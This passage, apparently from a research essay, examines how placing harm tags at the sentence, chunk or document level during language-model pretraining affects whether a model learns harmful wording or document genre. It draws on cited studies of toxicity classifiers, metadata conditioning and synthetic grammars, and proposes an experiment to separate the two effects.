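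In FineWeb, topical pages about hate and violence outnumber toxic ones by nearly 12 to 1. If a classifier wrongly flagged one in ten of the topical pages, those errors would make up more than half of the pages tagged as harmful for hate and violence. The model could then learn to connect the tag with the subject of hate, including news about it and arguments against it.

Errors of this kind are common. The researchers compared GPT-4o's labels with those of two experts, and 27% of the pages GPT-4o flagged as toxic for hate and violence were not toxic. They attribute its weak results in this category to "reporting" pages, which repeat a hateful statement without endorsing it. One remedy would be to give topical pages their own tag, so that the same subject appears after two different tags in the training text. The researchers trained classifiers on their labels but left training language models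 to future work.

### Four hard cases

The table shows how much placement matters for four kinds of text. It assumes that the labels for sentence and chunk tags come from a sentence classifier, with the maximum rule for chunks. The labels for document prefixes and scattered tags are assumed to come from a classifier that reads the whole page and judges it correctly.

| Text | Sentence tags | Chunk tags | Document prefix | Scattered tags |
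|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court judgment that quotes a slur | Harmful on the quotation | Harmful on the quotation and the reasoning around it | Harmless | None |
| Courteous sentence on a hate forum | Harmless | Harmful if there is abuse in the same chunk | Harmful | Warnings at random points on the page |
| Politely worded instructions for causing injury | Harmless throughout | Harmless throughout | Harmful | Warnings at random points on the page |
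| Medical text on self-harm | Harmful on sentences that describe it | Harmful on the passages around those sentences | Harmless | None |

With sentence tags, the model learns from the court judgment that the slur is harmful wherever it appears. Given the harmless tag, it would probably write "a racial slur" instead of quoting the slur, which suits a general chatbot better than a legal research tool. With a document prefix that marks the judgment harmless, the model learns that a slur can occur in a harmless document of this genre. Under the maximum rule, though, the quotation would give the whole judgment a harmful tag, and the model might learn to avoid writing about harassment cases at all.

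On a hate forum, "Welcome, and thank you for such a thoughtful post" is harmless wording, and a sentence tag labels it correctly. But the sentence also helps the forum recruit members. With a document prefix, the model trains on it as part of a harmful document. The drawback is that document tags always cover benign text too. This shouldn't teach the model that courtesy is harmful, because it also sees plenty of courtesy in clean documents.

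Sentence tags fail on a page of politely worded harmful instructions because the classifier rates every sentence harmless. The model then trains on the page as a series of harmless examples, and a developer who puts a harmless tag before each generated sentence could still get such a page. Chunk tags also fail unless the classifier scores each chunk as a whole. Even with a correct document label, the model has to learn the page's purpose, because the wording resembles that of any household guide.

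Medical text on self-harm has the opposite problem. *Towards Safer Pretraining* notes that an article on suicide prevention can look toxic to moderation tools because of words like "self-harm". With sentence tags, the model might learn to give the advice in such an article but avoid naming the condition the advice is for. Reading the whole page doesn't always prevent false flags. Of the pages that GPT-4o flagged as toxic for self-inflicted harm, 41% were not, although the experts' sample had only 12 toxic pages of this kind.

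### The case for learning genre

A developer might want the model to learn kinds of document because some text, such as the polite instructions and the fraudulent phone script, is harmful only as a whole. A model that has learned only harmful wording can't avoid producing such text. *Towards Safer Pretraining* argues that current moderation tools analyse sentences and miss harm in long pages, such as a forum thread on methods of self-harm.

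To test this, the researchers cut pages into 500-character pieces, scored each piece with Perspective API and kept the highest score for each page. This method found 51% of the toxic pages, while GPT-4o found 79%. The gap overstates the value of context because the researchers refined their GPT-4o prompt for this dataset, and Perspective API isn't designed for harms such as misinformation. In a cleaner comparison, they trained the same classifier to read either 512 or 1,024 tokens, and the longer input raised its F1 score only from 0.83 to 0.85.

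If a forum exists to promote hatred, a document tag is true of the whole text, which is also an advantage of CTRL's source codes. The risk is that the model associates the tag with forums in general rather than hate forums, which would also make it avoid writing like people on a cycling forum.

### Lower toxicity without harm labels

*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* gives evidence that genre alone can lower toxicity. The researchers trained a 1.6-billion-parameter model on 160 billion tokens of filtered web text. They put the domain name of the source, such as en.wikipedia.org, before each document until the final stage of training, which used plain text. No document had a harm label.

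The researchers then ran Korbak and colleagues' toxicity test on this model and on one with ordinary pretraining, with and without en.wikipedia.org as the prompt. The address lowered the average toxicity score for both models, but more for the model trained with addresses. The paper describes the reduction as "several-fold" and shows the scores only in a chart. The researchers trained each model once.

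A source address can have a strong effect because it carries a lot of information. Wikipedia was the most common source in the corpus but supplied only 0.256% of the documents. By the earlier formula, knowing that a page comes from Wikipedia saves log₂(1/0.00256), or 8.6 bits, while a harmless document tag in the invented corpus saves 0.15 bits. The ordinary model probably responded to the address because web pages often mention it near encyclopedic text.

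The samples started with only the address, so they could be on any subject. The model could get a lower score by writing more encyclopedia articles, which seldom contain insults, even if its forum threads stayed just as abusive. The same doubt applies to the main test of sentence tags, where Korbak and colleagues prompted the model with only the good token, so some of the 92% drop in toxicity could come from a change of genre or subject. Their red-teaming test is better evidence that the model learned wording, because the hostile prompts fixed the start of the text and the tagged model's replies were still much less toxic.

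Another experiment in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* suggests that a model can easily learn genre from an arbitrary label. The researchers replaced each address with a random string, so the label showed only which documents came from the same source. The model averaged 56.7% on ten benchmarks, the same as with real addresses and one point above ordinary pretraining. Short topic labels written by a language model, such as "technology leader biography", gave 56.6%. A harm tag is also an arbitrary label on a group of documents, and the model may connect it with anything the group has in common. The researchers didn't test whether the random strings could lower toxicity.

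A label tied to genre can also affect how well the model does on tasks unrelated to toxicity. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, the model scored 60.9% when the prompt began with the address of a trivia site, 54.7% with no address, and 53.6% with the address of 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts. If the model learns to associate a harmless tag with formal writing, the tag could make it better at some tasks and worse at others.

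### Short prompts and hidden types of document

The effect of genre labels also depends on the length of the prompt. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* studied this with artificial languages, in which the researchers knew the hidden type of every text. They generated each text in five steps, choosing one of two rule sets at each step, which gave 32 possible grammars. A label at the start revealed the choice for none, one, three or all five steps. They masked the label in half of the training texts.

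In the test, the researchers masked every label, had the models finish a text from its first few tokens, and counted how often the result was grammatical.

| Steps revealed by the label in training | 5-token prompt | 10-token prompt | 25-token prompt | 50-token prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0% | 83.4% | 81.6% | 83.4% |
| One | 80.2% | 82.0% | 88.4% | 86.0% |
| Three | 7.2% | 88.4% | 87.8% | 85.6% |
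| Five | 0% | 74.0% | 83.0% | 82.4% |

The researchers explain the pattern as follows:

1. A model trained without labels learns to infer the grammar from the text so far and then to continue by its rules.
2. A model trained with labels often gets part of the answer for free. It becomes better at inferring the rest of the grammar once it knows the label.
3. When the label is missing, this model first has to infer the label from the prompt, and it has had less practice at that.
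4. A short prompt contains too little evidence, so the model infers the wrong grammar and its continuation breaks the rules.
5. A long prompt makes the label easy to infer, so the model can benefit from what it learned in step 2.

They checked this with linear probes on the models' internal activations. After five tokens, the probes identified the hidden rules barely better than chance in models trained with three or five steps revealed. After 50 or 100 tokens, the probes did almost as well on these models as on the one trained without labels.

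These labels resemble genre labels, because each choice of rules affects the whole text. A harm tag with two values provides about as much information as the one-step label, and leaving out that label worsened results by less than a percentage point with five-token prompts. Leaving out a simple harm tag may therefore have little effect, while leaving out a detailed label that also names the source and the category of harm could worsen results more.

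When the developer supplies the harmless tag, the model has less to infer. A short question doesn't establish the genre, so the tag can strongly affect the kind of text the model writes. After several paragraphs of a thread, the genre is already clear, and a tag that works only through genre would do little to prevent an insult. A developer who tests a harmless tag only on short prompts could miss this weakness.

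Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, found a similar pattern on real text with a setup much like the one in *Beyond URLs*. When the prompts contained five worked examples, training with full web addresses raised the average benchmark score from 46.7% to 47.8%. Without examples, the gain was only 0.2 points. This fits the explanation, although worked examples also show the model the format of the task. They couldn't reproduce the benchmark gains from the two-stage training with domain names and plain text, but they used different data and didn't repeat the toxicity test.

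Fan and colleagues also trained with labels for a page's topic and format, using 24 categories of each. These labels didn't speed up training, but they gave useful control over the output. Supplying suitable labels at test time raised the benchmark average from 46.7% to 47.5%. Because the labels treat topic and format separately, a developer could use them to sort text for an experiment on what a model learns from harm tags.

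### An experiment that could separate the two

Such an experiment needs a corpus in which genre and toxicity vary independently. A research team could run it as follows:

1. Collect forum threads and articles on the same range of subjects.
2. Build two corpora with equal numbers of toxic documents. In the first, 40% of threads and 2.5% of articles are toxic, as in the example above. In the second, 10% of each are.
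3. Score every sentence once, and use the maximum rule to get chunk and document labels from the same scores.
4. On each corpus, train one small model with each placement and one without tags.
5. Generate text with the harmless tag, and measure genre, subject and toxicity separately.

In the second corpus, a harmless tag gives no information about genre at any placement, so the model would be making an error if it wrote a smaller share of threads after one. In the first corpus, the team could compare the share of threads with the ideal values of 19.8% for sentence tags, 18.5% for chunk tags and 13.3% for document tags. If the model with document tags wrote threads only 5% of the time, it would have linked the harmless tag to genre more strongly than the data justify. The team would need to supply a new sentence or chunk tag at the start of each new unit, or the effect of a missing tag could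 be mistaken for an effect of placement.

Running the tag swap on combinations of wording and genre that are rare in the first corpus would give the clearest evidence. The table shows how replacing the harmless tag with the harmful one should change each passage's probability for a model that has learned only wording and for one that has learned only genre.

| Passage | Change if the model learned wording | Change if the model learned genre |
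|---|---|---|
| Thread with an insult | More likely | More likely |
| Article with an insult | More likely | Less likely |
| Civil thread | Little change | More likely |
| Civil article | Little change | Less likely |

The article with an insult and the civil thread can show whether the model learns harmful wording or a kind of document, but an abusive thread can't, though it is the easiest example to find. Testing passages like the four hard cases would then show whether the results hold when a text's wording and purpose conflict.

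Linear probes could test the same question inside the model. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, introducing safety measures earlier in pretraining made it easier for a probe to separate safe from unsafe web text. But unsafe pages often differ from safe ones in subject and genre, so the probe could have used those differences. With the second corpus, the team could train a probe to detect insults in threads and test it on articles. If its accuracy fell to chance, that would mean the probe had relied on something specific to threads.

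The test prompts should also set the subject, so that a model can't lower its rate of toxic output simply by choosing a safer subject. HAVOC, a benchmark in *Towards Safer Pretraining*, does this with 10,376 openings taken from web pages. When an opening was safe or topical, six ordinary pretrained models continued it with toxic text 12.3% of the time on average.

The hardest part would be finding enough text for the rare combinations, such as articles containing insults aimed at the reader. The team could insert insults into clean articles, which would also make the labels certain, but the model might learn to detect the awkward joins. A language model could smooth the joins by rewriting the articles, but it would have to rewrite the clean documents too, or its style would reveal which ones were toxic.
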